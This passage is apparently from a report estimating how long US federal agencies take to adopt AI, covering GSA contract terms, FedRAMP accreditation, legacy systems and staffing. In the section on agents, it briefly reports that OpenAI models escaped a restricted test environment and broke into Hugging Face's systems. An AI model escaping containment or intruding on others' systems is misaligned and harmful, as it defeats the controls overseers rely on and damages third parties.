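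Standard terms should save agencies from negotiating their own. Most of the critics quoted in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) thought the final text was better than the drafts. GSA had dropped most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and now asks vendors for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the government market. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that nobody can tell what counts as the "unsolicited ideological content" that the government may test a model for.

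The terms can also interrupt adoption after an agency has bought a product. The government may suspend use of a model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension lasted only until the vendor had fixed the problem, but the final text has no such limit. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, so a vendor that finds the terms unacceptable could lose current customers. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued separate guidance on AI purchases four days after GSA's clause took effect. Companies that sell to both civilian and military buyers therefore have two sets of instructions to follow.

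### What a free offer saves

GSA hoped that low prices would make it easier for agencies to acquire AI. The closest precedent in government cloud adoption is a security upgrade that Microsoft offered government customers free for a trial period in the early 2020s. After cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, the Biden administration had asked technology companies for help, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services.

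ProPublica found that agencies which installed the upgrade were effectively locked in to paying higher subscription fees after the trial, because moving to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly. A former Microsoft salesperson told ProPublica that the plan had succeeded "beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" had been to support an urgent request from the administration to improve agencies' security. In that reply, Microsoft did not dispute the higher fees, which matter more than its motive when forecasting a budget.

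The free offer sped up adoption because agencies could install the product without first finding money for it. It also moved the budget decision to the end of the trial, when agencies had lost most of their bargaining power. The AI deals of 2025 likewise offered cheap access first and billed for usage about a year later.

Lock-in should be weaker for AI assistants than it was for Microsoft's upgrade. Staff can switch from one chat tool to another in an afternoon, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil already offers three. Agents are more like the upgrade, because once an agency has connected a vendor's agents to its records and rewritten its procedures around them, changing vendors means redoing much of that work. A forecaster should therefore expect low prices to bring forward the first use of agents and make the later budget decision harder to avoid.

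Low prices also leave every other wait in place: the $1 price did not spare ChatGPT the Pentagon's months of security testing.

A forecast can set the purchase delay close to zero for staff assistants bought through OneGov. If an agency's metered use outgrows its current budget, the forecast can reasonably assume a wait of up to 18 months for the next full budget round, or less if the agency can move money from elsewhere. For a new department-wide contract, JWCC's 17 months and the 25 months to JEDI's first award suggest a delay of about two years, or more than five if a losing bidder gets the contract frozen. Agents connected to records could fall into any of these groups. OpenAI's new deal includes some help with integration, but an agency that hires a contractor to build the connections must first make an ordinary purchase.

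## Estimating the delay from security accreditation

After an agency buys a cloud service, one of its officials has to sign an authorization to operate (ATO) before staff may use it. In late 2024 a vendor new to government could expect the FedRAMP process to take two to three years. Agencies often waited much less, because they could use a service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, and many used services that had never entered the programme. Accreditation will delay AI just as unevenly, because a company can now add a new model to an approved service without asking the government first, while a company with no approved service still has to go through a review.

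### From sponsor to reuse

According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a service goes through the traditional FedRAMP process in roughly this order:

1. The vendor finds a sponsor, meaning an agency that wants the service and will lead its review.
2. The vendor writes a security plan and hires an outside assessor, who tests the service and reports the results. The vendor then lists the weaknesses and how it will fix them.
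3. The sponsor reviews these documents and sends questions back to the vendor. If an official accepts the risk, the sponsor issues an ATO.
4. FedRAMP's office reviews the documents, so that other agencies can rely on them, and lists the service as authorised.
5. Any other agency can read the same documents and sign its own ATO without repeating the tests.

The sponsor can start using the service after step 3, so FedRAMP's own review delays only later agencies that choose to wait for it.

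Until May 2024 a vendor could also apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the technology chiefs of Defense, Homeland Security and GSA. The board picked the services it thought most useful and reviewed them itself, so those vendors needed no sponsor. FedRAMP closed this route two months before OMB issued the policy that called for a replacement. In a September letter to GSA, the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that vendors already under review had waited nearly a year for clear guidance. In August FedRAMP had promised to finish the reviews for some of them, but a month later it told at least one that it could proceed only by finding a sponsor.

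### Who pays for the review

Five agencies gave GAO cost estimates for 59 services that they sponsored from 2020 to 2022. Most estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, but the lowest was about $12,000 and the highest was $706,000. Veterans Affairs estimated an average of $380,000 per service for 27 services, or about $10 million over three years.

Vendors paid more, with eight reporting costs of between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, and $12.4 million in total. Four of the eight left out the cost of their own staff and contractors, so the lower figures are probably too low. One vendor that reported $367,000 had counted only the assessor's fee. Another that reported $3 million had included staff, contractors, the assessor and the work of rebuilding its systems to meet federal rules.

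The sponsor bears the government's cost of the first review, but every other agency benefits from that review, so each agency has good reason to let another go first. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used. Four vendors told GAO that they had struggled to find a sponsor, and officials at five of the six agencies GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service.

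AI companies faced the same shortage of agency sponsors. In FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?*, Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said that finding an interested agency could take months or years. Staff at the US Agency for International Development had discussed sponsoring OpenAI, but the administration effectively shut down the agency before it did so.

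### How long the steps took

The published durations come from different people and cover different steps.

| Step | Time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor | months to years | Bitko |
| Review of a new product | 12 to 18 months | Business Software Alliance, 2023 |
| FedRAMP's final review | over 1 year, at times nearly 2 | FedRAMP, on late 2024 |
| Whole process once a vendor has a sponsor | 2 to 3 years | FedRAMP, on late 2024 |
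| Approval of a change to an approved service | 4 to 12 months | Business Software Alliance, 2023 |

The Business Software Alliance represents vendors, who gain from making the process look slow. FedRAMP's figures are at least as long, but they come from a post describing how bad things were before its new managers took over (FedRAMP, 2025). Both sources had a reason to stress the delays, so the table probably describes a slow case better than a typical one.

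Services spent much of the final review waiting in a queue. Nearly 90 were waiting when fiscal 2025 began, and FedRAMP had planned to finish 50 that year. At that rate, the last service in the queue would have waited about 1.8 years, close to the upper figure for the final review.

FedRAMP cleared the queue by September 2025 and said it had cut its final review to under 30 days. It completed 144 authorisations that year, after little more than 350 in the previous 13 years. It did this partly by putting nearly all its staff on the backlog and by changing the purpose of the review. Reviewers now checked that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate the risk themselves.

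The 30 days cover only step 4, the final review. If that review used to take one to two years of a two-to-three-year process, the earlier steps took about a year, and clearing FedRAMP's queue does not shorten them. A forecaster who takes "under 30 days" as the total time a new vendor needs could underestimate it by about a year.

### What the authorisation counts show

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) counted 390 authorisations at the 24 largest agencies in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019. By April 2023 there were 1,478, about 60% more. Each authorisation is one agency's approval of one service. Only 300 services were authorised in April 2023, so on average about five of the 24 agencies had approved each one. Agencies were clearly reusing authorisations, at least for the popular services.

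The pace slowed, however, from about 257 new authorisations a year across the 24 agencies in the first period to 147 a year in the second. GAO doesn't explain the drop. Agencies may have already approved the services they most wanted, or the queue may have kept new ones out. Six agencies had at least 100 authorisations each while 13 had fewer than 50, so a forecast based on the government-wide total would be too optimistic for most agencies.

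The series is hard to extend because FedRAMP stopped publishing its reuse figures in July 2026, according to its website changelog. A forecaster who wants to know how many agencies have approved a particular AI service now has to ask the vendor or the agencies.

The counts also omit much cloud use. OMB made FedRAMP compulsory in 2011, and agencies had until June 2014 to make their existing services comply. Five years after that deadline, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they did not always use the programme. One was using 90 unauthorised services and the other 14 were using 157 between them, or about one unauthorised service for every four authorisations.

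Nine agencies, down from 15, reported unauthorised services to OMB for the last quarter of 2022, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The drop may overstate progress, because Treasury and Veterans Affairs both told GAO that they had used unauthorised services, yet neither is among the nine. The data also exclude the Defense Department. Officials said agencies used these services because some met a specific need and others were already in use before FedRAMP existed. OMB did little to stop them because it was not monitoring compliance adequately.

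### Microsoft's GCC High

The longest review documented in any detail was of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department sponsored Microsoft's GCC High. Microsoft's outside assessor and the department each evaluated it, and in early 2020 Justice approved it and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's office started its review that April.

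Reviewers wanted diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult for every service in the package, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where data was encrypted and decrypted in transit. The exchange went on for three years. Microsoft's main contact with the government, John Bergin, blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail.

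In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had spent 480 hours on it over 42 months. That is 12 weeks of work for one person, so nearly all of the elapsed time was spent waiting for answers and meetings.

Justice officials pressed FedRAMP to approve GCC High. Pete Waterman, who became director in the summer of 2024, restarted the review with a new team, which managed to examine only two of the services in the package. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless approved the product on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. According to the team's summary, FedRAMP did so because a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. By then the Energy Department and much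 of the defence industry relied on it.

FedRAMP's review of GCC High lasted 56 months, and Justice had approved the product before the review began. A forecaster who dated adoption from the FedRAMP approval would place it almost five years too late for Justice, and too late by varying amounts for the agencies that followed. Justice had to wait only for its own evaluation. During the review, other agencies could treat Justice's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards, and FedRAMP's website listed GCC High as "in process".

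Microsoft could withstand a long review better than most vendors. Once its product was running across the Justice Department, the department could not easily remove it, and FedRAMP would have disrupted several agencies by refusing it. FedRAMP could turn down a start-up with no government customers without disrupting any agency. A small AI company facing 56 months in review would probably have given up on selling to the government.

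Agencies can use an AI company's models before the company itself is accredited. In spring 2025, ChatGPT was already in use at the Treasury, NASA and the National Institutes of Health, although FedRAMP's website listed none of the prominent generative AI start-ups. OpenAI had made its models available through Microsoft's approved cloud, and Anthropic through Amazon's and Palantir's. Bitko called this the best course for a company that supplies only the model, because the cloud provider has already met most of the hundreds of security requirements.

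### The 20x reform

On 25 July 2024, OMB replaced FedRAMP's founding policy and told the programme to approve more services, faster, with more automation. GSA announced the resulting process, FedRAMP 20x, the following March. Vendors in the traditional process describe their security in long written documents, whereas those using 20x supply evidence, much of it automated, that they meet a set of measurable outcomes called Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP warns vendors that more than 150 other rules still apply. FedRAMP's office issues the certificate itself, so a vendor doesn't need a sponsor.

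Class A is the entry level of FedRAMP's four new classes. A vendor can apply for it with a SOC 2 Type II, an audit report that business customers commonly request. Once the vendor has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving up to Class B or higher. Class C is closest to the old moderate level, which accounted for 76% of the authorisations that GAO counted in 2023.

| Event | Date | Months after OMB's order |
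|---|---|---|
| GSA announces 20x | March 2025 | 8 |
| First pilot approvals, low impact | July 2025 | 12 |
| First pilot approvals, moderate impact | by March 2026 | 20 |
| First Class A certificate | August 2026 | 25 |
| First full Class C certificate | about the end of October 2026 | 27 |

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certificate. FedRAMP had opened applications for that class on 31 August (FedRAMP, 2026), so Perplexity needed about two months. That is probably close to the minimum, because FedRAMP had published the final rules in June, giving companies time to prepare. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process by early November. At its fiscal 2025 pace, FedRAMP would need about eight months to work through that many.

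Agencies did not have to wait 27 months to benefit. ChatGPT holds a Class C certificate from the pilot phase, and Google's Gemini for Government holds a Class B. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, though it admits it lacks the data to show this. As with GCC High, the formal approval date is weak evidence of when people began using the product.

FedRAMP has run three to five months behind its plans. In September 2025 it expected to finish the moderate pilot by December and to open the process to all low and moderate services by March 2026. It finished the pilot in March and opened Classes B and C at the end of August. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 accounts for about six weeks of the delay. FedRAMP now plans to pilot Class D, for the most sensitive unclassified systems, in late 2026 and to open it in early 2027. If that schedule slips by the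 same amount, vendors could apply for Class D in the middle of 2027.

Meanwhile, FedRAMP is retiring the traditional agency route. Its 2025 plan was to do so by the middle of fiscal 2027, around March 2027, for low- and moderate-impact services and by September 2027 for high-impact ones. On 1 December 2026 it announced the first steps toward closing it. When FedRAMP closed the Joint Authorization Board's route in 2024, it left vendors stranded because it had no replacement ready. This time it has one, but by the start of November it had issued only one full Class C certificate and none in Classes B or D, so vendors halfway through the traditional process have some reason to worry.

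### The "rubber stamp" criticism

Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the programme is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, cut FedRAMP's staff and budget early on. In March 2026 the programme had about two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, while issuing record numbers of approvals. ProPublica also objects that vendors choose and pay the assessors. A former reviewer said that two assessment firms in the GCC High case told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet.

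GSA answered that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. It also said that vendors' payments create no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical standards. With the first answer, GSA concedes much of the criticism. OMB's 2024 order had called for an expert programme that could validate cloud providers' security claims, but GSA now leaves that judgement to the agencies, which have not always made it carefully. In 2019 GAO found gaps in the authorisation documents of all four agencies it examined closely.

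A rough calculation supports the critics on workload. If FedRAMP had spent the 480 hours it spent on GCC High on each of the 144 services it approved in fiscal 2025, it would have needed about 69,000 hours. Two dozen employees work perhaps 43,000 hours a year. GCC High was unusually large, so most services may need far less time, and contractors add some capacity. But the office could not have examined every product as closely as it tried to examine Microsoft's.

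FedRAMP has become stricter with vendors after approval. Every quarter it tests whether they respond to its messages, and under its rules vendors that fail to respond lose their certificates. In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, Waterman and his chief of staff describe 20x as a move from one-off assessments to constant checking. This could catch a vendor that lets its security slip, but it is less likely to expose the kind of design flaw reviewers suspected in GCC High, because they learned about that by asking for diagrams.

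The faster pace may not last, because FedRAMP has become stricter after a breach before. In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers stole emails from senior officials through a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had approved. The White House asked for a briefing, after which Conrad believed he had its support to stand firm. Within months he ended the GCC High review. A serious breach at an AI vendor with a 20x certificate could have a similar effect, so a forecast should include some chance that accreditation slows again, perhaps to the year or more that final reviews took in 2024.

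### Adding models to an approved service

Until 2026, a vendor that wanted to add a new model to an approved AI service needed permission from the agency official responsible. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a page it now keeps only for reference, describes the procedure. The vendor met with the official and wrote a request that included an analysis of the security impact. An assessor wrote a test plan, and the official had to approve both documents before the vendor made the change. The assessor then tested the result, and the official could still order the vendor to reverse it. If the process took the four to 12 months that the Business Software Alliance reported, a model could be a generation old by the time agencies got it.

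In February 2026, FedRAMP dropped the requirement for vendors that adopt a new procedure (FedRAMP, *Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). OMB had asked for this in its July 2024 order, so the change took 19 months. FedRAMP wanted most vendors with traditional authorisations to adopt the procedure by the end of 2026. It becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027, but those vendors have a grace period until June.

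Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the vendor decides which type of change it is making:

- If it adds a model to an approved AI service and sends no federal data to a new service, it has to tell its customers within ten business days after it has finished.
- If it adds an AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as by training on that data or by bringing in another company's service, it has to give notice 30 business days before it starts, and again ten business days before.
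- If the change would move the whole service to a different certification class, it needs a new assessment.

FedRAMP already classed new models as "adaptive" changes under the old procedure, and the only difference now is that providers no longer need permission to make them. FedRAMP argues in its introduction to the standard that an agency that approves a service accepts that the provider will keep improving it.

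A forecaster can therefore set the accreditation delay close to zero for a model hosted on a cloud that the agency already uses. AWS released Fable 5.1 to government and commercial customers on the same day, as one would expect under these rules. The delay returns if the model runs on its maker's own servers and the agency has approved only the cloud provider, because the agency's data would go to a new service. It can also return if the vendor is under a formal plan to correct its failings, since FedRAMP may require such a company to get advance approval.

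An inherited approval covers only the vendor's service, so an agency that builds its own software on top of a model has to authorise that software as well. Homeland Security and Treasury included the cost of such work in their estimates to GAO, which is one reason Treasury's figures are so high. FedRAMP also doesn't check whether a product does its job. Conrad, who now works for the security company Zscaler, told FedScoop that the review covers only the protection of federal data. A new model that reads benefits claims less accurately than the old one could therefore reach an agency as easily as a better one. GSA's new contract clause requires vendors to report a material drop in performance, but an agency that depends on a model's answers will still want to test each model itself.

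### What agents change

Products marketed as agents can obtain FedRAMP certification. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Vanta, which sells software for managing security compliance, had obtained the certificate for a platform it markets as "agentic". Certification becomes difficult when an agent can act on an agency's records.

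A vendor that adds such an agent to an approved assistant has to decide which kind of change it is. An agent that opens and edits case files clearly affects federal data differently from a chat window, so the vendor should give 30 business days' notice, or about six weeks. But the vendor classifies the change itself, and a vendor that regards the agent as just another feature could tell its customers after adding it. FedRAMP can ask for the records of that decision, but it is unclear how closely its staff of two dozen will check them.

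The agency's own approval is likely to take longer than the notice period. A chat assistant can leak a document, but an agent with permission to change records can also corrupt or delete them. If those are police, health or financial records, officials will often rate the system high-impact. The corresponding 20x class, Class D, is not yet open, so for now a vendor needs a traditional high-impact authorisation. Only 17% of the authorisations that GAO counted in 2023 were at that level.

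Agents also give officials a reason to be stricter with every other vendor. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Waterman responded that companies that cannot quickly fix dangerous flaws should not sell to agencies. FedRAMP expects vendors to deal with serious flaws in internet-facing systems within two to four days, but some vendors say they don't have the resources. If FedRAMP enforces the deadline, an agency could lose a service that it has already approved and connected to its records.

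No agency has published how long it takes to approve an agent with access to its records, so any figure is a guess. The old change procedure is probably the nearest precedent, because it also required an impact analysis, a test by an assessor and an official's signature. It took four to 12 months, which is a reasonable starting estimate for each system an agency connects, though the upper end is safer for a high-impact system. Connecting several systems under one approval would take less time per system, but reviewing them one after another with the same few security staff could take years.

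## Estimating the delay from old systems, staffing and incentives

An agency can buy a cloud service, approve it and still leave it unused for years while an old system does the work. Homeland Security planned to replace its fingerprint database with a cloud-based one by the end of 2018, but in September 2026 it missed its latest deadline. In AI adoption, this kind of delay mainly affects AI agents that work with an agency's records.

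An agency that wants to move a benefits system it wrote in the 1970s, for example, first has to work out what the system does. Programmers have added rules to the code for decades, often without recording them anywhere else. The database may hold the same claimant under several names, and other agencies may collect files from it every night in a format that nobody can change without warning them. Few people still know the old programming language, and not many in government know the new tools. The official in charge also has a reason to wait, since they take the blame if payments stop on the day of the switch, and claimants notice nothing if it goes well.

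### Plans with no end for the old system

Kundra's 2010 order required agencies to write a plan for each service they moved to the cloud, including how they would retire the old system. When GAO checked 20 of these plans at seven agencies in 2012, it found gaps in 19. Seven plans had no cost estimate, five had no milestones and 11 had no performance goals. None of the 14 plans for services that replaced an existing one explained how the agency would shut the old system down. The only complete plan was for Treasury software that handles documents and freedom-of-information requests. Treasury had been using that software since before 2010, and it had not replaced an older system.

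Officials told GAO that the missing information was irrelevant or had not been available when they wrote the plans. The State Department objected that retirement plans did not apply to cloud services it was already running, but GAO stood by its recommendation. The gaps did not stop agencies from starting, since all seven met the first deadline. They matter more for finishing the move to the cloud, because an agency that never schedules the old system's shutdown can end up paying for both systems, as Treasury sometimes did.

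By 2014 the same seven agencies had still not considered the cloud for about 67% of their IT investments. They told GAO that most of these were old systems in maintenance, and that they would consider the cloud when modernising or replacing them. OMB's policy was for agencies to consider the cloud whatever a system's age.

Treasury had not assessed 189 of its 319 legacy investments, and GAO asked it to set dates for doing so. In July 2018 Treasury officials replied that the department assesses a system only after deciding to replace, redevelop or retire it. GAO thought such decisions were unlikely in the foreseeable future and closed the recommendation as not implemented. Other agencies were slow to finish their assessments. Homeland Security finished in August 2016, HHS that November and the State Department by January 2018, more than three years after the audit. In 2019 GAO looked at 16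 agencies and found that only 10 had guidance for assessing investments, and that 12 had at least ten investments they had not fully assessed.

Treasury's position is easy to defend because moving a system costs least when the agency has to rewrite it anyway, and an assessment achieves little without money to act on it. HHS assessed everything and still reported no completed migrations in the 2019 audit. But under Treasury's rule, old systems move to the cloud only as fast as the department replaces them, which is very slowly.

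### Old code on new machines

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) scored 69 systems on age, security, running costs and other attributes. The 24 largest agencies had named these systems when asked for the three they most needed to modernise. The 11 that scored worst were 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight of them used outdated languages such as COBOL, which dates from around 1960.

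Two of the 11 old systems process taxes for the Treasury. Their software is 51 and 59 years old, but their oldest hardware is no more than a year old, because the Treasury keeps buying new machines and running the old code on them. Renting machines from a cloud provider would solve little, because the problem is the code.

The 24 agencies planned to spend 79% of their IT budgets in fiscal 2025 on running what they already had, which left about a fifth for anything new. They also still neglect shutting down old systems. Treasury's inspector general for tax reported in 2024 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had chosen 107 old systems to retire but had specific plans for decommissioning only two of them.

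GAO's earlier list, from June 2019, gives a rough replacement rate, though not every modernised system moves to the cloud. By February 2025, agencies had modernised 28 of the 65 systems on it, were working on 34 and had not started on three. They expected to finish 17 of the 34 within two years. If they do, they will pass the halfway mark of 33 systems roughly six to eight years after GAO made the list. A replacement that an agency has yet to begin will probably take longer, because some of the work on these systems had probably started before 2019 and some of the dates will slip. The Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control replacements take over 12 years on average, not counting planning.

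### Homeland Security's fingerprint database

Homeland Security's Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT) checks fingerprints, faces and irises for visa, border and immigration staff. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security centralizes control over the government's largest biometrics database*, the department's biometrics office holds more than 300 million profiles, and IDENT runs on niche hardware and can handle nearly half a million queries a day. The department is replacing it with Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology (HART), which Nextgov's *DHS Faces Rising Costs as Planned Biometrics Cloud Gets Pushed Back* (2021) described as a move to the cloud.

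The department approved its first schedule in April 2016. It has revised the schedule three times, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) and a 2023 GAO audit of the programme.

| Date of plan | First working version due | Slip from the previous plan |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | December 2018 | |
| May 2019 | December 2020 | 24 months |
| May 2022 | September 2023 | 33 months |
| October 2023 | September 2026 | 36 months |

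Each slip was longer than the one before, so the department was not getting better at estimating. *DHS biometric overhaul remains tied to Thales as HART deadline passes* (Kimery, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the last date had gone by with IDENT apparently still in service. The department had planned to deliver the first version in 32 months, and ten and a half years have now passed.

The budget shrank only because the plan now covers the first of the four original stages. In 2016 the department expected to pay $4.7 billion for all four. The current plan costs $2.9 billion, including upkeep.

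Programme officials blamed contract delays, funding shortages, technical obstacles, an overly complex design that forced them to redo work, and disputes with the contractor over what the requirements meant. The department took over fitting the parts together in October 2022 and put its chief information officer in charge of HART in September 2024. Hiring freezes then left five posts empty, including that of the data architect, and the government shutdown in autumn 2025 used up the team's three-month lead on its schedule. HART showed two of its four required capabilities in tests in 2023, but GAO reported that testers had not independently confirmed either.

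None of these causes has much to do with renting computers, except perhaps the technical obstacles. The Defense Department successfully moved its biometric database to the cloud, according to Biometric Update's *DOD advances biometric security while DHS faces privacy concerns*, so fingerprint records do not by themselves rule out a migration. If Defense moved its system largely unchanged while Homeland Security redesigned its system during the move, that would explain much of the difference.

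HART is an extreme case, but delay is normal for the department's large programmes. Fifteen of the 19 with approved goals had revised them by September 2025, and most of those programmes had postponed full delivery.

Delay can also continue after an agency installs the new product. Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records before it began replacing them with a commercial system in 2017. The new system was running at five medical centres by the end of 2022, but the department paused the rollout in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the system did not meet their expectations. By the end of 2024 it had added one more site and announced that it would resume the rollout.

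### Too few people to do the work

In 2012, Homeland Security officials told GAO that it was hard to deliver cloud services without direct knowledge of the technology, and an HHS official described having to teach staff an entirely new set of tools. The shortage has lasted, and in GAO's 2026 audit, 10 of 24 agencies said limited resources hindered them in hiring cloud staff. The Education Department's student aid office partly blamed understaffing for delays in retiring two old systems, and expected to spend at least $26.5 million keeping one of them running longer than planned.

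AI skills are scarcer still. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, a 2026 report from the think tank Brookings, found that agencies have posted more than 56,000 technical job listings since 2016, and just under 3% of them mention AI. The number that mention AI rose from none in 2016 to 318 in 2024, about 8% of that year's technical listings. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about 125 a year, some 60% below 2024, though the 2024 count may include jobs that were not full-time.

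Agencies may also have lost many of the people they had just hired. At least a quarter of the AI job listings date from 2024 or later, so people hired through them were often still on probation, and easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration cut the workforce in 2025. Brookings could not determine how many left.

Job listings exaggerate the staff shortage, because some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption mention neither AI nor technology, and because agencies buy much of their expertise from contractors. Among AI uses for which agencies gave details, contractors helped to build 72% of those in full operation but only about half of those still in preparation. Brookings suggests that either agencies are becoming more capable or they can build prototypes but need outside help to finish them. An AI agent connected to a benefits database needs people who understand both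 the model and the database, including details such as why it has three fields for a date of birth. Contractors can supply people who understand models, but those people are less likely to know the database.

### Why officials wait

A State Department official told GAO in 2012 that leaks of sensitive information had made the department more cautious about moving to the cloud. Some HHS divisions held back because the White House had ordered the move before anyone had published guidance on how to do it.

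The rewards for adopting cloud services were small. By 2014 the seven agencies could report savings from only 22 of their 101 cloud services, partly because they had adopted many of the others to improve a service rather than to cut its cost. Savings have also been small at the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to pay for replacing old systems. GAO reported in December 2023 that 24 projects had so far saved $14.8 million of an expected total of about $756 million. Agencies are generally expected to repay the fund's awards out of savings or later budgets, so an official who applies for the money takes on a debt as well as the risk of failure.

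Brookings heard much the same when it interviewed current and former technologists at eight agencies about AI. Several who had expanded a pilot into wider use said it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. White House directives under both Biden and Trump also helped them justify the risk. Without that backing, Brookings argues, even talented staff may choose the safer, more conventional option. These accounts are limited evidence of why other efforts failed, since some of those may also have had supportive supervisors. But *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Roisman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar view from a private meeting of officials, companies and academics in December 2024, where one participant called senior backing critical for recruiting AI staff.

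AI gives officials new reasons for caution. An administrator can trace a wrong answer from an ordinary database step by step, but may be unable to explain why a model recommended refusing a claim. Brookings also points to automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious hardship. The Dutch failure helped bring down that country's government. And because the Trump administration has tied AI to job cuts, some employees may see little to gain from making it work.

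Pressure from above works against this caution, and an official today could well get into trouble for adopting too little AI. Under similar pressure from Cloud First, agencies most often chose to move email, websites and collaboration tools. They will probably respond the same way to a White House target for AI, meeting it with chat assistants and leaving case records until later.

### Which AI uses need a migration

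An employee who asks a model to draft a letter or summarise a report supplies the text and copies out the answer, so the agency's old systems don't have to change. Brookings names the State Department's StateChat and GSA's USAi as tools of this kind. Old systems have done little to slow such tools at the Defense Department, which manages contracts on a 60-year-old system that it had no plan to modernise when GAO asked. Within about ten months of GenAI.mil's opening, 1.7 million people had used it.

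Agents that work on case records depend on those old systems to varying degrees. An agency can give an agent a copy of its records to read without changing the original code, but the copy has to be accurate and current. The IRS cannot get a real-time view of a taxpayer's account from its main file of individual tax data, so an agent using that file could tell a caller that a payment had not arrived when it had. Participants in the Hague meetings also stressed that AI needs well-organised data, and that agencies have to pay people to organise it before they see any benefit.

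An agent that changes records also has to follow every rule in the old code, including the undocumented ones. The table gives a judgement of how much each cause delays each use.

| Cause of delay | Drafting and summarising | Agents that read records | Agents that change records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | None | Small, if a copy will do | Large |
| Tangled data | None | Large | Large |
| Scarce skills | Small | Medium | Large |
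| Officials' caution | Small | Medium | Large |

The delay depends largely on whether AI agents need new systems or only a connection to the old ones. Agents can operate software through its screens, as a clerk does, so an agency that accepted this could keep its 50-year-old code and avoid a replacement lasting many years. It would still have to test the agent on real cases and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. If it wanted to survey the public about the results, it might also need OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes six to nine months.

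Frontier models may also speed up the replacement of old systems, since they can read old code, document its rules and write the new version. HART's delays suggest that the gain would be limited. Of the five causes that officials gave, faster programming would have eased the technical obstacles and repeated work, but not the contract delays, the lack of money, the disputes over requirements or the government shutdown.

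A forecaster can therefore set the delay from old systems at zero for drafting and summarising. If an agent can work through a copy or the existing screens, the wait depends mostly on data cleaning, testing and approval, and no agency has published how long those take together. If the agency has to replace the system first, six to eight years is a reasonable starting estimate, and 12 or more is plausible for a system as critical as air traffic control. That period starts when the agency commits to a replacement, which may be a long way off at Treasury. If an agency has already set a replacement date, the forecaster can start from that date and allow for slippage. Agriculture, for example, plans to replace its 41-year-old personnel and payroll system by 2031, but the plan that GAO saw did not describe the work involved.

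## Checking the estimates against other countries' cloud programmes

Other governments that ordered a move to the cloud struggled with old systems and staff shortages, much as US agencies did. The UK and the Netherlands avoided a FedRAMP-style queue by letting each department judge cloud services for itself, and Australia switched to that approach in 2020. European governments have also faced a delay that doesn't appear in the US record, because the largest cloud suppliers are American and some governments don't want a foreign company or state to control their data. The same objection applies to frontier AI, where it is harder to work around.

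### Buying from a catalogue in the UK

The UK made cloud services easy to buy before it told departments to buy them. In February 2012 it opened G-Cloud, a catalogue of services from suppliers that had already agreed terms with the government. A department could place an order and pay for what it used without running a full competition. After a year, nearly 460 suppliers offered more than 3,200 services, according to the Government Digital Service's *The journey in the Cloud has just begun* (2013).

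Departments could order from the G-Cloud catalogue and still keep most of their old computing. In the UK government's *Government adopts 'Cloud First' policy for public sector IT*, the minister Francis Maude said that many departments already used G-Cloud but that IT costs were still too high. His remedy was a Cloud First rule, introduced in 2013. The *Government Cloud First policy* requires central departments to choose public cloud by default and justify anything else, but only strongly recommends this to the rest of the public sector. The Government Digital Service was still restating the rule three years later, in *We are renewing our Cloud First commitment* (2016).

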